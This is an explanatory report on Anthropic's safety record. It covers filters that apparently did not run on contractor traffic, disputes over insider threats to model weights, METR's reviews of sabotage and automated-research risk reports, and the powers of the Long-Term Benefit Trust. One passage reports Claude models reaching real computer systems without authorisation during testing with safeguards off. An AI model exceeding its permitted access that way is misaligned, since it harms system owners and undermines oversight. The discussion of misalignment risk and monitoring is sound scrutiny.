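Anthropic's models were not properly tested and secured. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap began the same month Anthropic announced the filters. No one could have learned of the gap from a published plan, though it is not evidence that the filters fail when they are running.

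### Who counts as an insider?

Stein-Perlman judged security on a scale from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which stops the most capable states. These levels are separate from Anthropic's ASLs. He thought SL3 was right for the models of 2025, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them or let them spread. He thought only SL5 would give real assurance, but he did not think even a safety-focused company should adopt it alone while less careful rivals continued developing AI.

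Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams, which he considered enough. His doubts came from a footnote. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic made what it called "a minor revision" to the RSP. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded any insider who had access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

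Stein-Perlman thought this probably covered many people. He argued that a company vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, who can act through those insiders. He presumed Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet the old one.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had made much the same criticism the day after the release. He pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered, and that the company had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights. The timing made him suspect that Anthropic had been out of compliance before the change, though he also listed innocent explanations, such as temporary protections that had met the old standard but cost too much to keep. Anthropic argued that theft contributed little to the danger of amateurs making weapons. Greenblatt had some sympathy with this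 argument for Opus 4, but noted that the same standard would have to protect later models that could speed up AI research, which rivals and states would have much more reason to steal.

Anthropic still had controls on the excluded insiders, though it no longer claimed to be highly protected against them. It reported more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3. Employees who need access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires automatically. The company also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

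Some of the report's other figures are less impressive than they look. Anthropic said that 5.2% of its staff worked on security, meeting its commitment of 5–10%. A year earlier, it had put the figure at around 8% and expected it to grow. The security team may still have grown, since the percentage also depends on the size of the whole company. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the company's controls and suggested improvements, but the report did not include their findings. Anthropic said it still had to reduce exceptions to its controls.

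The footnote caused another dispute in November 2025. habryka, who had worked on AI Lab Watch's design, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the policy required protection against corporate espionage teams, including any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the cloud companies that host Claude. He thought Anthropic probably could not provide this protection. He thought its security choices contradicted the policy, though he did not consider them especially reckless.

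Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. In a follow-up he said the May revision dealt with habryka's concern. Karnofsky agreed that the revision put this threat out of scope, because he took "insiders" to include people at partner companies who had authorised access. habryka answered that everyone he had asked thought the word meant people who worked for Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would have expected 50 to 100. Stein-Perlman shared habryka's reading.

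Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and he doubted that those companies' executives would approve a theft. Even habryka estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. He later added that he considered partner staff without authorised access in scope, and that his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though the judgment was not his to make. By then the two disagreed mainly about how good Anthropic's defences were, which habryka had no way to check.

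### Plans for more powerful models

Stein-Perlman considered misuse by customers a fairly small problem. He worried much more about states stealing the weights of future models, and about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. He argued that if other groups could immediately steal an AI that greatly sped up research, its developer could not slow down for safety without the risk of being overtaken.

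Anthropic was the only one of the four companies that said it wanted to protect its weights against states, which it planned to do by the time AI dramatically accelerated progress. Stein-Perlman said that without a more detailed plan, this was no better than "trust us," and he didn't think the company was on track. He expected companies to abandon such plans because strong security is expensive. Anthropic dropped its commitment six months later. Stein-Perlman had suggested that companies that found SL5 too expensive should instead have much better security than competitors, prepare to prove it, say openly that the situation is bad because everyone is rushing, and try to coordinate so that all of them can improve.

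Anthropic had promised that it would write a case identifying the main misalignment risks, and explaining how it had reduced them, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Stein-Perlman thought this was too vague to constrain the company, although he credited Anthropic with good research and believed it could write a more convincing plan. Two months after his post, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a practice version of the case for the models then in use. They concluded that the risk of a misaligned model contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic also published two reviews of their report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

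### Outside checks

Such a review would have been a surprise in May 2024. Stein-Perlman wrote in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. Many people interested in AI safety had mistakenly believed that METR routinely tested models before release.

He wanted evaluators to have deeper access than customers, including a version of the model without safety filters or training to refuse harmful requests. If testers with these advantages cannot get a model to do something dangerous, customers probably cannot either. To judge the danger from stolen weights, testers need even deeper access, because a thief could alter the model freely. He did not accept red teaming as a substitute. Companies typically asked several experts to spend about ten hours each on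 it, while a specialist team might have spent 10,000 hours developing its tests.

Anthropic had said that working with METR took a lot of scientific and engineering support. A commenter with inside knowledge of the work, responding to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, gave a more mundane account, saying that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems while METR needed a model that stayed online, and that both organisations kept changing their contacts. Another reader had heard from an employee of one of the companies that outside evaluators were slow and much worse at eliciting abilities. The RE-Bench scores, though uncertain, suggest the opposite about elicitation in Anthropic's case.

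The argument resumed in October 2024, when Stein-Perlman called for strong outside auditing of the RSP. Hatfield-Dodds replied that he knew of nobody who could do it, and that an audit seemed to him "a fabricated option" rather than something Anthropic lacked the ambition to try. He pointed out that METR had denied carrying out such audits. Stein-Perlman answered that METR had lacked the necessary access and had worked under a confidentiality agreement, and that Anthropic could change both.

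A METR employee then joined the discussion, saying that METR had limited staff and could not promise thorough tests at short notice, but that companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. The employee said it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that nobody could do anything useful. METR could review a draft policy, go through a checklist of good testing practice, or place an observer inside a company, all of which took less work than a full evaluation.

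Anthropic has since become considerably more open. It shared unredacted drafts with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR agreed with its conclusion. In its March 2026 review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak.

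METR was more critical in its next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published on 8 May. Anthropic had claimed in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to settle the matter, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR describes problems with this survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the answer of an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as evidence of safety.

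Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic was expected to say so in a revised report. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it warned that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. It recommended a larger survey with an option such as "below 1%". METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it, for example if people chose the direction and AI did everything else.

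METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this largely on its own tests and on the months that Opus 4.6 had been in public use without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Stein-Perlman had made a similar complaint in June 2025, but METR's reviewers had seen private material. Evidence from public use is also unavailable before a model is released, which is when Stein-Perlman wanted outsiders to test it.

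The review had other limits. Anthropic could veto its publication, although it neither did so nor removed anything, and METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information. Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover its security controls and misuse safeguards, but METR reviewed only the section on automated research, so its findings do not settle the dispute about insiders.

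Testing models without safeguards has also carried risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents, reported in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR.

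The Trust can also request outside reviews. It had not requested one for Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report when *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) urged it to do so next time.

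## Could the Long-Term Benefit Trust overrule Anthropic's stockholders?

The Trust cannot overrule anyone directly, but it chooses and removes directors, who oversee the company and its chief executive. In 2024 Stein-Perlman argued that stockholders might be able to take this power away if they disliked how the Trust used it, and that Anthropic had published too little for outsiders to know whether they could. By late 2026 the Trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Outside investors had few votes to use against it, but the company's founders had gained new powers.

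### How the Trust works

In an ordinary American company, only the stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them. Anthropic argued that this pushes directors to put investors' returns first, and that this is a poor fit for a technology that could badly harm people who have no dealings with the company. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not make its directors answer to the public, so it created the Trust to try to address this.

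Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. Two years later it created Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock is worth almost nothing as an investment, but it carries the right to elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It would also get advance notice of certain major decisions.

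The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and CEO. They can ask the company for information, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, such as confidential customer data. Anthropic picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation.

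Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to change it if the design failed. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power.

### The argument from secrecy

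Stein-Perlman argued in a May 2024 AI Lab Watch post that if stockholders could use the failsafe to rewrite the Trust without the trustees' consent, its independence depended on how large a majority they needed. Anthropic had not published the percentages, and a 60% threshold would be much easier to reach than a 95% one. Stein-Perlman also thought Amazon and Google might control a large fraction of the shares, in which case a few investors who cared about profit could reach even a high threshold. Stockholders might never have to vote, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid doing anything stockholders disliked.

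He also worried about the lawyers' statement that the company could "enforce" the Trust, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. He didn't know what this meant.

He then asked why Anthropic kept the details private. He could hardly see how publishing them, or even just the percentages, would hurt the company much unless the terms were weak and made it look bad, so he took the silence as a sign that they were weak. In any case, he wrote, Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders opposed.

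He objected to Anthropic's secrecy about the Trust. He wanted the company to publish the rules for changing the Trust, promise to announce any changes, and say whether the Trust had elected anyone yet. He thought it might also be enough for an auditor to read the Trust Agreement, the legal document that governs the Trust, and publish an opinion of it. He did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible. He thought perhaps another group should be able to step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, or simply to satisfy investors.

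The shakiest part of this argument is inferring from Anthropic's silence that the Trust is weak. Private companies often keep agreements with their investors confidential, and a company that expects to negotiate with new investors has a reason to do so whether or not the terms make the Trust weak. But Anthropic cited the Trust as evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit, so it had more reason than most companies to disclose the terms.

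### What the certificate of incorporation contained

The next month Stein-Perlman checked part of this by obtaining Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the company's charter, from the State of Delaware. He wrote about it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's provisions in either of two ways, both due to become harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a third director.

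| Way to approve a change | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Either** all three of these groups agree: | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock (early investors) | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock (later investors) | Majority | 75% |
| **Or** all voting stock together, without the Trust's | 75% | 85% |

Simple majorities of the three groups were enough at first. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's description was "odd and misleading" if this was what it meant by supermajorities, though the company might have been describing the Trust Agreement instead. Outside investors could not use the first route alone, because a majority of the founders' stock had to agree. They could use the second only if opponents of the change held no more than 25% of the votes, or 15% from November 2025. Stein-Perlman could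 not tell how likely that was because he didn't know who held which stock.

Amazon owns about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%, but they have less power to overrule the Trust than AI Lab Watch had feared. The stockholder thresholds for doing so excluded non-voting preferred stock, and both companies' shares are now non-voting, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

A change to the Trust's provisions also needed the votes of at least 75% of the board, or four directors on a board of five. If the Trust had elected three of the five, the other two would need the votes of at least two of the Trust's directors. The Trust could also remove the directors it had elected, so they had a reason to listen to it. Stein-Perlman wrote that the board-vote rule would apparently give the Trust "tons of independence".

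Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers had mentioned the board vote in their public accounts. This weakens the argument that Anthropic's secrecy suggests the Trust is weak, because Anthropic had left out a term that made the Trust look strong as well as the percentages that might have made it look weak.

Stein-Perlman found other protections too, such as a requirement that Anthropic give the Trust five days' notice before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the votes. He thought a 2% trigger might be better but didn't know how much it would burden the company. He warned that he was not a lawyer and would probably miss a well-hidden loophole. Overall, he called the absence of bad news a small positive update.

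By then he was mainly worried about the Trust Agreement, which he still couldn't see. The certificate protects the Class T stock, but the Trust Agreement governs the trustees who vote it. If stockholders could rewrite the agreement to change how trustees are chosen, they could control the Trust's votes without touching the certificate. Morley and colleagues had written that the certificate, the Trust Agreement and the other key agreements shared the same amendment rules, which suggests that the unpublished thresholds were similar. But they summarized those rules as letting a supermajority of stockholders act alone, and did not mention a board vote.

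The enforcement clause has a more innocent explanation. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which has a stated aim but no such beneficiaries, so someone else needs the right to hold the trustees to that aim. On this reading, stockholders can make the trustees follow the Trust's purpose but cannot replace it with their own. Stein-Perlman welcomed an explanation of the clause, though he had not verified it and remained somewhat suspicious. Another reader guessed that the minimum holding period was meant to stop activist investors from buying a large stake just to challenge the Trust.

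### Late appointments and empty seats

Anthropic had planned for the Trust to elect its first director in September 2023. When Stein-Perlman published his first post, the company had not said whether this had happened. A few days later, it announced that the Trust had elected Jay Kreps, a software executive.

One commenter was about 75% confident that Anthropic had missed its own deadline and was making the announcement to save face, but guessed that the appointment had been under way for a while. Another reply attributed the timing to coincidence or to questions inside the company. Someone also noticed that TIME was about to publish articles about Anthropic. Nobody in the discussion could establish the motive, but the announcement came eight months after the planned date. The appointment also didn't enlarge the board to five as planned, because another director had left.

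Stein-Perlman was glad about the election but soon became concerned about two departures from the Trust. Matheny had resigned in December 2023 to avoid a possible conflict of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano had left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The Trust had replaced neither by the end of May. Stein-Perlman regarded them as its two AI safety experts and thought it might be "quite concerning" if people without that background took their places. He was also disappointed that he had not heard about the departures earlier.

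Anthropic later listed its directors and trustees on a main page of its website, along with the reasons for the two resignations. He greeted this with "hooray" because he expected the company to keep the page current and outsiders to learn of changes quickly.

### Would a majority of the board be enough?

Some readers doubted that the board itself had much power. One thought employees and managers had far more in practice. Another cared most about whether Anthropic could pause for months or years, and doubted that Amazon and Google would have invested billions in a company whose trustees or staff could cause such a pause. Others replied that the investors might think a long pause unlikely, or might accept some risk of losing everything for a high expected profit.

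OpenAI's experience supports the first of these doubts. Its board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not keep him out. It dismissed him on 17 November 2023, and four days later he was back, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

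Stein-Perlman agreed that power in an AI company may not match what its documents say, but his post was about the narrower concern that the documents themselves might give the Trust no real power. For the same reason, he welcomed the Trust's oversight of the RSP but thought it mattered much less than the Trust's board seats.

### The Trust after the share offering

In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic filed to go public, loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who elected each director. The board had seven seats. Common stockholders elected Dario Amodei, the CEO, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred stockholders elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The Trust had the other four seats and had filled three with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and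 Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been empty since Kreps resigned in May.

The Trust therefore had the right to elect a majority of the board but had not fully used it. The Trust had elected three of the six sitting directors, and the stockholders had elected the other three. Under the charter then in force, the CEO broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split along those lines. The seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

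The Trust also had a vacancy. Its four members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health specialist who chairs the Trust and has been on it from the start; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None comes from AI safety research, an outcome Stein-Perlman had worried about in 2024. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

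The share offering in November 2026 changed who elects the other three directors. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, and ordinary stockholders split the remaining 49.9%. The general vote fills the three seats that the Trust does not, so the founders can fill all three themselves. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, adds that issuing more ordinary shares does not dilute the founders' majority. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary stockholders.

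Stein-Perlman had feared profit-seeking investors, but they can now do little against the Trust in the general vote. The founders have more influence over it. 凤凰网 reports that for one of the Trust's four board seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve an appointment, or a removal without alleged misconduct, and put the decision to a vote of employees. Without that seat, the Trust would choose only three of the seven directors.

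Daniela Amodei sits on this committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that stock exchange rules would normally require the committee to be independent. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls a majority of its board seats, so the Trust's own power allows a founder to sit on a committee that can challenge the Trust's choices. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

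Stockholders may also be able to end the Trust. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) covered a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the Trust. loops found no such power in the charter of October 2026, under which Class T stock could become ordinary stock only if the Trust agreed, and reasoned that the mechanism must be in the Trust Agreement, which was still unpublished. The Trust also appeared to have signed an unpublished Voting Agreement, and loops could not rule out that it obliged the Trust to choose directors in a certain way. loops thought Anthropic might publish both documents as part of the offering.

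In the filing, Anthropic did plan for the possible disappearance of the Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose if someone not bound by that purpose came to hold the stock. The Reuters report does not give the size of the vote that could end the Trust, the kind of figure Stein-Perlman asked for in 2024.

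The Trust's influence should grow as the founders leave. Once most of them have gone, their special share will disappear and the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. Companies have used this structure to resist hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic until then and the Trust to run it afterwards.
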